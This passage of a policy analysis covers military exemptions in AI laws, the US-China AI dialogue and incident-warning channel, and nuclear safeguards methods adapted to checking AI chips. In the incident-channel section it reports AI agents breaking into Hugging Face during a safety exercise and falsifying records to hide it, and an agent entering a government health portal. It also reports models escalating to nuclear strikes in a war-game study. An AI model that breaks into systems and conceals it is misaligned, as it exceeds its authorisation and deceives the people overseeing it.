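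The Pentagon's worry is understandable, because no commander wants software that might refuse an order during a battle. But a company can see little of what happens on a classified network, so it has to rely on its contract and on the refusals it has trained into the model. The more reliably a model refuses forbidden uses, the less an army may want to buy it, and the army can turn to a supplier with fewer conditions. A foreign government would therefore be unwise to treat a company's terms of use as a limit on what American forces do with AI. DeepSeek's terms are even weaker, because it published its main R1 model under a licence that does not restrict military use, so the PLA did not need its permission.

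### Laws that leave out the armed forces

Lawmakers have mostly distinguished civilian from military AI by its use. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that suppliers sell or customers use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of organisation is involved. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies still has to meet the EU's rules for the civilian market. An army that buys a commercial model may therefore get one that its developer has tested under civilian law, but the act does not govern what the army does with it.

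The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, treats national security and national defence differently. Under Article 3(2), members need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. The difference matters for intelligence agencies, because a government may choose to apply the convention to them.

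China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Although the article does not mention the PLA, the PLA can use a model internally without coming under these rules. Article 54 of China's Data Security Law (2021) separately leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

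Many of the countries that *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines have similar exclusions. Governments often set rules for military AI in unpublished documents, so an outsider who finds no rule cannot tell whether one exists. Two governments that compare their AI laws would therefore learn a good deal about each other's rules for public chatbots but almost nothing about how each controls its army's models.

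### International rules for civilian AI only

Some researchers accept this limit and would build international rules for civilian AI first. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would check whether each country enforces agreed minimum standards on its companies. Countries that pass could refuse to import AI-reliant goods from countries that fail, and refuse to sell them specialised chips.

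The proposal is modeled on civil aviation. A UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if their government does not meet the agency's standards. National regulators do most of the inspecting. Trager and colleagues think that governments with leading AI companies would find this arrangement easier to accept than foreign inspectors, who might learn the companies' secrets.

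They give several reasons for leaving out the military:

- Private companies build most of the advanced models. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, and the US government about $3 billion.
- Governments were already discussing rules for civilian AI and had international models to copy.
- Arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian rules should not have to wait for it.
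- Military technology depends on civilian technology, so safer civilian models might make military systems safer too. Governments could also try out methods of monitoring on civilian AI before they use them on armies.

Trager and colleagues' proposal defines civilian AI as everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence. But they also say that the distinction depends on how people apply the technology. These two criteria conflict when an army adopts a commercial model, which is civilian under the definition but military by application.

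A more serious objection is that the exempted part may contain the greatest dangers. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) asked five commercially available models to play the leaders of rival countries, with options ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The models chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but all five showed some tendency to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Most of them occasionally chose violent escalation, including nuclear attack. This suggests that a model that passes tests for civilian customers might still behave badly in a military role, although a simulation with older models cannot show what a real army would do with people in charge.

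An exemption for military work might also encourage governments to place dangerous projects that could not meet the civilian standards under military authority. India's freedom to decide which reactors were civilian created a similar problem, but a reactor is much harder to reclassify quietly than a software project.

Trager and colleagues call the regulation of military AI urgent and want governments to work on it at the same time as civilian AI. Their case for starting with companies is still strong because companies build most of the advanced models. It would be stronger if the standards required developers to test military uses before delivering a model to an army, since civilian oversight is likely to end at that point.

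### Arms control for military AI only

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, would instead limit military AI and leave civilian development largely alone. They define military AI as systems that armed forces develop, operate or use. Read literally, that definition covers the PLA hospital's use of a model but not a private company's work on the same model.

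Among other measures, Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting the compute (processing power) that armed forces use for AI. Such limits are controversial for civilian models because they could slow useful research and concentrate power in a few companies. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that compute is more closely related to danger in military systems than in civilian ones, but they present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test.

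The limit would be easy to avoid if it applied only to the armed forces' own computing. A company could train a model in a civilian data centre, and the armed forces could then adapt it with very little compute. If the limit also applied to the company's training, it would restrict civilian development, which Fujimoto and Benz want to avoid. They acknowledge that inspectors would struggle to separate civilian from military AI, and compare this to the problem facing the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal inspection system after decades of negotiation.

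A more modest suggestion is for governments to begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling each other more about their military AI research. These measures don't require a precise boundary between civilian and military AI, because each side decides what to reveal. They would also reduce the risk that one government mistakes a malfunction in the other's system for an attack. But a government could keep its most worrying project secret and still appear cooperative.

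### How American blacklists sort Chinese AI institutions

The US Commerce Department restricts Chinese AI institutions individually and for different reasons, by adding them to its Entity List. It added the speech-recognition company iFlytek in 2019 over the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a developer of large language models, saying it was helping to modernise China's military. It added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that March. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of what it calls Chinese military companies, and added Tencent to it in January 2025.

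The lists miss many of the PLA's suppliers. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the universities and non-state companies among the repeat contract winners faced no American sanctions. If Washington added hundreds more names, it would restrict many people who do no military work. CSET's *China is using the private sector to advance military AI* quotes Sam Bresnick, a co-author of the study, warning that there was "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy".

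Some of the listed institutions also work on AI safety. Zhipu signed a set of international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, eight months before the United States listed it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped organise a meeting in March 2024 where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on dangers that no AI system should be allowed to create. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation has ties to both the military and safety research. It won five of the PLA contracts in CSET's study, and it employs Yi Zeng, a well-known researcher on AI ethics and safety. The Institute's winning these contracts does not show that Zeng worked on them.

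A listing restricts exports but does not forbid conversation. Officials usually refuse the export licences it requires. Published research generally does not need a licence, so an American scientist can discuss a published paper with a researcher at Zhipu. Unpublished software for testing models may need a licence, and advanced chips do.

Universities and companies may also be more cautious than the law requires, because a partnership can become a political problem. In September 2024 a House committee criticised American research ties with institutions close to China's arms industry. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended one with Tsinghua. Tsinghua employs several of the Chinese scientists who have worked with Western colleagues on AI risks.

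RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends subjects that would mostly avoid these restrictions, such as risk management, agreed danger thresholds and incident reporting. It notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so Americans could learn from China's experience. These subjects would suit the dialogue the two governments opened in 2026, but they leave out some of the most useful technical work. For example, a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks would help safety researchers in both countries, but RAND warns that a developer could also use it to train a model to carry them out.

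## What have the United States and China agreed on AI safety?

By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. These agreements consist of a few sentences in official statements and some remarks to reporters. None is a treaty, and the public texts leave most practical details open.

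### From California to Washington, 2023 to 2026

On 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also restored military contacts, which China had cut in 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. Different officials therefore handled AI safety and military communication from the start.

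The United States and China held their first AI meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. An official from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American team, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese team, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second meeting.

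Biden and Xi reached one specific agreement, affirming in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had announced plans to do otherwise, so the agreement required little of them. But it concerned one of the most secret military decisions either government makes, which civilian safety talks would normally leave out.

The Geneva talks did not continue after the American president changed in January 2025. Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of that summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, as Asia Society notes.

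Both governments put the agreement in writing after Xi's visit to Washington in September. The American version appeared late on 25 September in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. The ChinaTechNews article *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two versions match almost word for word on the two main points, a dialogue about "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

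The American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it "AI". Researchers normally use superintelligence for a hypothetical system far more capable than any person, but Trump prefers it as a name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use his term. The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows the two terms mean the same thing, but it could cause trouble in a dispute over whether an accident with an ordinary AI system was serious enough to report.

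The two texts also differ slightly on timing. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it in November.

### Did the November exchange take place?

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also confirmed the plan for a direct channel, and warned listeners to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. The Treasury released the prepared text, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes it at length.

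Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, a wider promise than the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

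Those two phrases set different limits. If the rule covers any military decision, it rules out a defensive gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles, a type navies have used since about 1980. If it covers only major actions, it allows that gun and perhaps a drone that chooses a single target. Neither government has publicly explained how the promise would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

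The Chinese wording was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries the state news agency's summary, in which Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI should always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting also promised greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account.

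The presidents discussed AI in November, as their governments had promised. It is unclear from public accounts whether officials also held a working session of the dialogue. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions neither a session nor progress on the incident channel. The November exchange appears to have produced a political promise about military AI, but no known agreement on how to test models or report accidents.

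### Who sits at the table

Bessent leads on the American side because the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations he runs. His department has no special knowledge of AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want a role. Asia Society also lists the institutions that could matter in each country, and the main ones compare as follows.

| Task | United States | China |
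|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); nuclear weapons laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes |
| Rules for AI services | No agency can block a model's release | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Cyber defence and intelligence | National Security Agency (NSA); National Cyber Director | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
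| Industry and trade | Commerce Department; Treasury | Planning commission; industry and commerce ministries |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Armed forces | Pentagon | PLA, through its own channel |

No public document shows either military taking part. The PLA follows AI through its own commission, whose local teams look for useful commercial inventions and report them up the chain of command. China's diplomats cannot give the PLA orders, so a foreign ministry delegation could promise action by civilian regulators, but a promise about the PLA would need Xi's authority.

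The American side is less clearly civilian than it looks, because the NSA, which has some of the government's best AI experts, belongs to the Defense Department, and its director also commands the country's military cyber forces. Asia Society thinks the NSA is unlikely to take part in the first stages of cooperation. But leaving it out of talks on AI that breaks into computers would exclude many of the Americans who understand the subject best.

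The two countries' safety institutes do not match either. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is a government office, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it test their models. The nearest Chinese equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and institutes that opened in February 2025. It does not test models itself, but several members do. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the American export blacklist, which would make it an awkward partner.

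Neither government has said whether companies will attend. Asia Society argues that any agreement needs a way to include their input, because the people who best understand AI models work in small teams at the leading developers.

### Expertise without authority

According to Asia Society, the talks are hindered by mistrust and by an "expertise-authority gap": in both countries, the people who know how to test an advanced model have little power to act on the results, and the officials with that power don't know how to test one. If the two presidents agree to cooperate but no agency can both measure a risk and enforce a response, their agreement provides little more than a way to talk.

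CAISI is its main American example. The office cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and companies let it test their models voluntarily. In April 2026, the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. That order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, but compliance is voluntary.

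China has issued many more binding rules for AI than the United States. The Cyberspace Administration reviews chatbots before companies release them to the public, and a national standards committee has published a detailed list of AI dangers, including loss of control and help with biological or nuclear weapons. But the administration's expertise is mainly in information control and data security, and no Chinese agency has clear responsibility for judging whether a model could, for example, help someone make a virus.

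Asia Society applies the same explanation to the Geneva talks, which diplomats and White House staff conducted. The explanation is only partial, because the two delegations also wanted to discuss different things, and engineers could not have settled a dispute over export controls. Agencies may also be weak because leaders do not care much about the subject, since a president who wanted a strong testing office could ask Congress to fund one. The argument is more convincing about the work that follows an agreement. Washington and Moscow could open their crisis hotline in 1963 with little more than teleprinters, translators and duty officers, but comparing tests of AI models takes years of work by specialists on both sides.

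### What an incident channel needs

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by itself, for example by searching websites or writing and running code. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, describes two recent cases of agents entering systems without permission. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified records to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health data.

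Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, officials may learn of an accident from the newspapers, too late to warn anyone. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days would be too long to wait for a warning about a break-in that is still going on.

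The governments also have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents. Triolo would include any case of an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings but many more of them, most about trivial events, while Chan's might produce a warning only after the harm had occurred. A sensible compromise would be to report any break-in at listed types of site, such as hospitals and power companies, and other incidents only once they cause harm.

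Someone with technical knowledge must also be on duty at each end. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says the real questions are how an incident is defined and "who sits at each end". Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements had not identified the staff or explained what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

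The last requirement is a way to protect secrets. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful in a crisis, but that its survival will depend on how the two sides handle sensitive information. A government will stop sending warnings if the other side uses them to attack its networks or embarrass its companies.

### When an American agent breaks into a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that looks for security flaws, and the agent leaves the test network and gets into a hospital's records in Shanghai. A working channel might operate like this:

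1. The company notices the agent's traffic, shuts the agent down and tells American officials.
2. The officials check that a hospital break-in meets the agreed threshold.
3. They tell their Chinese counterparts when it began, which internet addresses the agent used and which machines it reached.
4. Chinese engineers block those addresses, look for anything the agent left behind and confirm that the activity has stopped.

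The hospital needs to know about the flaw that let the agent in so that it can repair its system, but the same software may run in thousands of American offices, and Chinese intelligence could use the flaw against them. The Americans could tell the software's maker first and give China the details once a repair is available. Until then, the hospital could disconnect the affected machines.

China would also have to decide whether to believe the message. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* The Straits Times quotes, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. A warning helps only if accidents lead to warnings more often than attacks do. If Chinese officials start out thinking an accident and an attack equally likely, then:

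chance of an attack, given a warning = A ÷ (A + B)

If 30 per cent of attackers would send a false warning as cover (A) and 90 per cent of accidents lead to a genuine one (B), a warning lowers the chance that an incident was an attack from 50 to 25 per cent. Silence raises it to about 88 per cent, because nearly every accident would have produced a warning. A reliable channel therefore makes silence suspicious, so a country that joins one has to keep reporting.

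Now suppose the agent belongs to the American armed forces. They would have no duty to tell a civilian office about a secret project, and a warning would reveal that they had an agent able to break into Chinese networks. They might report only one accident in five. If one attacker in ten sent a false warning, silence would leave the chance of an attack almost unchanged, at about 53 per cent. China would then learn almost nothing from the channel in the case where a mistake could be most dangerous.

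If the attack on the hospital involved a military agent, a truthful claim that it was an accident would also be harder to believe, because the agent had been built for attacking. The message might also go to the wrong people, since a Chinese technology official could not speak for the PLA. The two countries already have military hotlines, but these have sometimes failed. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

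Governments have included military accidents in such arrangements before. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. The agreement did not require them to show each other the weapon. An AI agreement could require a warning about any agent, military or civilian, that reaches a hospital or a nuclear command system, and ask only for the information the other side needs to stop it. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders, who can speak for their armed forces.

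### Which safety research could rivals share?

An incident channel requires little joint research, but Bessent also wants to compare methods of testing models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide which research is safe to share. The decision depends on whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm, for instance by hiding a weakness in a shared tool.

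Bucknall and colleagues apply these concerns to four areas of research: ways to verify claims about AI systems, shared protocols, technical infrastructure, and evaluations of what models can do. They conclude that verification and shared protocols may suit cooperation between rivals.

Verification is a good subject for cooperation because a tool for checking what a data centre is doing does not make anyone's AI models more capable. The two countries also have a reason to build such tools together, since neither would trust a device that the other had designed alone. They can reduce the risk of a hidden weakness by publishing the design and letting engineers from both sides examine it.

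Protocols are agreed procedures, such as how long to test a model before release or whom to call when a test goes wrong. A developer can follow them without showing its model to a partner. Joint infrastructure, such as a secure computing facility for shared experiments, creates more chances for theft or sabotage because it brings the two countries' equipment and staff into closer contact.

Evaluations carry more risk because a developer can also use a test for training. Access is another problem. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers want access to the systems they are asked to assess, and that Washington may see this as an attempt to obtain American technology. The Commerce Department used export rules in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so a joint test of such a model would have needed an exception.

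Bessent's plan to exchange "best practices" for testing falls between the two categories. The governments could compare procedures, including who runs the tests and what happens if a model fails, without much danger. Comparing the tests themselves would be harder because the US government's benchmark for cyber skills is classified under the American order of June 2026.

Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers could be an easier subject, because neither country wants to help terrorists or more states get such weapons. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models since April 2024 and helped the company build a filter that detects dangerous nuclear questions. China would learn little from a filter that blocks basic bomb-making questions, because it already knows how to make nuclear weapons. The examples used to train the filter are more sensitive,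 because they might reveal which details American weapons designers consider most important.

### Would safer AI be more useful to the military?

RAND warned in January 2025 that help with AI safety could strengthen China's armed forces even if no secrets leaked. Armies hesitate to rely on software that fails unpredictably. If American advice makes Chinese models more reliable and easier to control, China's military may use them in more important roles. RAND compares this to providing "seatbelts and brakes" that let a driver go faster. It also cites the American fear that locks on Pakistani nuclear weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness.

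Some safety methods are also useful for other purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that score better. The method can train a chatbot to refuse to help with a crime or a military assistant to follow orders. Research on how models work internally aims to make them easier to trust, but in a few cases it has also led to more efficient designs. Those would be valuable to Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips.

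One reply is that China's researchers are skilled enough to discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts much of this but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI began to improve much faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a new training method private, but a weak one against sharing methods that American researchers have already published.

Another reply is that the effect of American safety advice depends on what the PLA would do without it. If the PLA would otherwise wait for reliable AI, the advice might lead it to put AI in charge of weapons sooner, but if it would use unreliable AI anyway, the advice would make an accident less likely. Nobody outside the PLA knows which is closer to the truth, and the answer probably differs between a logistics program and a missile system. RAND worries about a middle case, in which a system becomes good enough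 for the PLA to adopt but still fails often enough to start a crisis.

The warning therefore applies mainly to techniques that make models more dependable. It hardly applies to an incident channel, because reporting that an agent has escaped does not improve the agent. But RAND cautions that even some of the non-technical subjects it recommends might encourage faster deployment.

### The case against the talks

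Some Americans doubt that China wants the same thing from the dialogue as the United States. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on anything that might slow the race. According to VOA, he told a panel that September's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows. Others point to Chinese hacking of American infrastructure and to Chinese developers who train their models on the output of American ones. They argue that the United States would be discussing cyber risks with a government that is causing many of them.

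Chinese sceptics have their own grounds for distrust. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the problems it had introduced. From Beijing, American concern about AI safety can look like another reason to keep China behind, especially when the American developers also work for the Pentagon. China would also rather discuss AI rules in bodies where the United States would have less influence, either the UN or a world AI organisation that China wants to base in Shanghai.

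These objections are strong against an ambitious treaty. Chan, who supports dialogue, also considers a "grand bargain" very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times. The objections are weaker against a channel for warnings, which does not require either country to slow down, share chips or trust the other's intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline the year after the Cuban missile crisis, while both were still building missiles to aim at each other.

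A more serious danger is that both governments will treat the announcement as sufficient. An incident channel without staff or a threshold could do harm if officials relied on it in a crisis and found nobody at the other end who understood the message. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could name the people responsible for the channel and test it with a simulated accident without settling their disputes over chips.

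## How can promises be checked when the military side stays closed?

An incident channel needs little checking, because each government soon learns whether the other sends warnings. A promise to limit weapons or AI systems is harder to check, especially if it also binds armed forces whose sites are closed. Inspectors who visit only civilian sites can show that nothing has left those sites for the military, but not what the military already has, makes for itself or is doing.

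The IAEA limits its yearly conclusions to what it has under safeguards, so they can be true even of a country that is building more warheads. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for India, Israel and Pakistan, the agency concluded that the items under safeguards had remained in peaceful activities. For the five recognised nuclear powers, it concluded that the material in the facilities it had selected was either still in peaceful use or had left safeguards in a way the agreements allow.

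Inspecting civilian facilities can still limit the military if it depends on something it can get only from them. If an army has no reactor, enrichment plant or foreign supplier of its own, and inspectors find all the civilian plutonium in place, the army has no plutonium. If it has its own reactor, the same inspection shows only that it has not added civilian plutonium to its stock. Most nuclear-armed states have their own military production, so civilian inspections do little to limit them. AI may be different, because armed forces and companies mostly get their advanced chips from the same few factories.

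### How inspectors notice missing plutonium

Suppose a civilian store starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15. It should end the year with 105. If inspectors find 97, 8 kilograms are missing, the amount the IAEA calls a significant quantity.

Measuring everything again at each visit would take too long, so inspectors seal the containers they have measured. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it cannot prevent it. For decades the IAEA used a wire loop closed by a small metal cap with a unique pattern of scratches inside. IAEA staff recorded the pattern beforehand and checked it again when they took the cap back. Cameras record the containers and doors between visits. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements.

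Acton explains that safeguards work mainly by deterrence, because a government that expects inspectors to expose it early has less reason to try to take nuclear material. Safeguards do not physically prevent it from doing so. People often compare them to a burglar alarm, which is useful only if someone responds, and the IAEA has to leave most of the response to governments.

### How many containers to check

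Inspectors can usually detect a large theft by checking a small random sample. Suppose that a store has N containers, that a thief has emptied d of them, and that inspectors check n. Any one empty container escapes the sample with a chance of 1 − n/N, so all d of them escape with a chance of about (1 − n/N)^d. If inspectors accept a chance β of missing the theft, they can solve for the number of checks:

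n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Take a store with 1,000 containers that hold 100 grams of plutonium each. A thief who wants 8 kilograms has to empty 80 of them. For a 95 per cent chance of noticing, β is 0.05:

n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/80)) ≈ 37

Inspectors need to check fewer than 4 per cent of the containers because the thief has to empty so many. If the same plutonium were in 100 containers of 1 kilogram each, the thief would have to empty only eight, and inspectors would have to check 32.

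The calculation assumes that every container holds the same mass and that the thief takes an equal amount from each one he touches, as *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality* mentions. It also assumes perfect measurement. If an instrument detects a tampered container only half the time, inspectors need about 74 checks instead of 37.

A careful thief might take 10 grams from each of 800 containers. Two random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of these containers, but a detector that shows only whether plutonium is present would miss the shortage. Inspectors therefore test many containers quickly for large losses and measure a few precisely for small losses. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* teaches this approach as multiple method sampling.

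The number N comes from the state's own declaration, so inspectors cannot sample a container in a store the state did not declare, however well they choose.

### Managed access and information barriers

A state will sometimes let inspectors into a sensitive site if it can hide the secrets there. Under managed access, the two sides agree which question the inspectors have to answer, and the host hides whatever they do not need to see. Staff may cover equipment, switch off screens or lock away documents. To find out what a covered machine has been processing, for example, an inspector can wipe dust from nearby surfaces and have a laboratory analyse it.

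The IAEA's Additional Protocol allows managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that could help others build weapons, but the arrangements must still let the agency reach a credible conclusion. That requirement is the main difference from the photographs that Russian weapons sites sent to American teams, which showed only what each site's own photographer chose to record. Brazil used similar reasoning when it let inspectors check an enrichment plant but kept its centrifuges behind panels.

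Managed access is not enough when the secret is the object that inspectors have to measure. Detailed radiation readings from a warhead component could reveal how much plutonium it contains and how its designers shaped it. An information barrier is a closed box that takes these readings and shows only a yes or a no:

1. The host places a sealed container in front of the detectors.
2. A computer inside the box compares the readings with limits that both sides have agreed.
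3. A light shows whether the object passed, and the computer erases the readings.

One test checks whether a container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium suitable for weapons. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 give off gamma rays of different energies, so a detector can measure their ratio. Plutonium-240 atoms also split on their own and release several neutrons together, so counting these bursts gives the mass of plutonium-240. If a container has 0.3 kilograms of plutonium-240 and 16 times as much plutonium-239, the total is about 5.1 kilograms. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, inspectors would see a green light but not the measurements.

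The host may fear that the box secretly stores the readings, while the inspectors may fear that the host has built it to show green whatever it measures. To address both fears, the two sides can design the box together, test it on material with no secrets, and build several copies so that inspectors can choose one at random to take apart. Simple electronics help because it is harder to hide something in a circuit that both sides fully understand.

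### The Trilateral Initiative

Under the Trilateral Initiative, Russia, the United States and the IAEA spent six years working out how to use information barriers on plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. The Russian atomic energy minister, the American energy secretary and the head of the IAEA launched the initiative in Vienna on 17 September 1996 (Nicholas, 2023, *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative*).

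The two governments wanted to show that material they had removed from weapons would not go back into them, which their existing arrangements could not do. In 1993 the United States had offered the IAEA 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium to inspect, but it could withdraw the material at any time. Ordinary inspections would also have exposed weapon secrets to the IAEA's inspectors, who come from many countries, which risked breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

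Shea, who headed the IAEA office for the initiative from beginning to end, describes the negotiators' choices in *The Trilateral Initiative*. They could have accepted only material that its owner had already processed to remove all secrets, which would have required no new methods. At the other extreme, inspectors could have followed warheads from the moment crews took them off their missiles. The negotiators settled on accepting secret weapon components and checking that each contained enough weapon-grade plutonium, without trying to prove that it came from a warhead.

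They first looked for an instrument that could measure a component without restrictions and without revealing anything secret. They found none, so they designed tests that would work behind an information barrier. To pass, a container had to hold plutonium with at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, and a total mass above the minimum agreed for that facility.

Inspectors would also have followed the components to a plant that turned them into ordinary reactor material. The IAEA would have monitored the plant without watching the work inside, by checking the sealed containers going in, using normal methods to measure the plutonium coming out, and watching the perimeter. Once a year, inspectors would have entered under managed access to confirm that no components had piled up inside and that nobody had made a hidden opening in the walls. However, Shea notes that the two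 countries would have had to build such plants to agreed plans, which they never discussed.

The negotiators used a looser standard than the IAEA's usual 8 kilograms. They planned to detect a loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock, which they thought could signal a strategic change. In a separate agreement in 2000, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. One per cent of that is 340 kilograms, or about 42 times the IAEA's figure. Such a loss would be alarming in a country without nuclear weapons, but it matters less in one with thousands of warheads. If the stock were in 1,000 equal containers, inspectors would have to check about 259 for a 95 per cent chance of detecting that ten were missing.

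By late 2001 the parties had nearly agreed on a model legal text and mostly settled the arrangements for two storage sites, at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. Their joint working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification, but neither country ever signed an agreement to begin it.

The initiative ended mostly for political reasons. George W. Bush's administration did not support the disarmament programme that had endorsed it in 2000, and Vladimir Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. The separate plutonium agreement had also drawn attention away, and the IAEA heard about that agreement only when the talks were almost over. In a later conference abstract, Shea wrote that the new administrations decided to end the effort, "call it a success, and walk away".

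Shea had an interest in presenting his project as ready, and he accepts that significant practical issues remained. But scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype measuring system in 2009, which supports his view that the engineering was not the main obstacle. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still be a basis for agreements with nuclear-armed states. Such agreements would still cover only the material a government chose to submit. An inspector could confirm that 1,000 components were in a store without knowing how many warheads were outside it.

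### Counting AI chips

Researchers have borrowed many of these ideas for AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, ask how a government could check another country's large AI projects, by which they mean thousands of advanced chips working for several months. The inspected country would declare its data centres and what it used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

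- the chips did the work that the country declared;
- that work followed the agreed rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large job;
- the country had no large hidden data centre.

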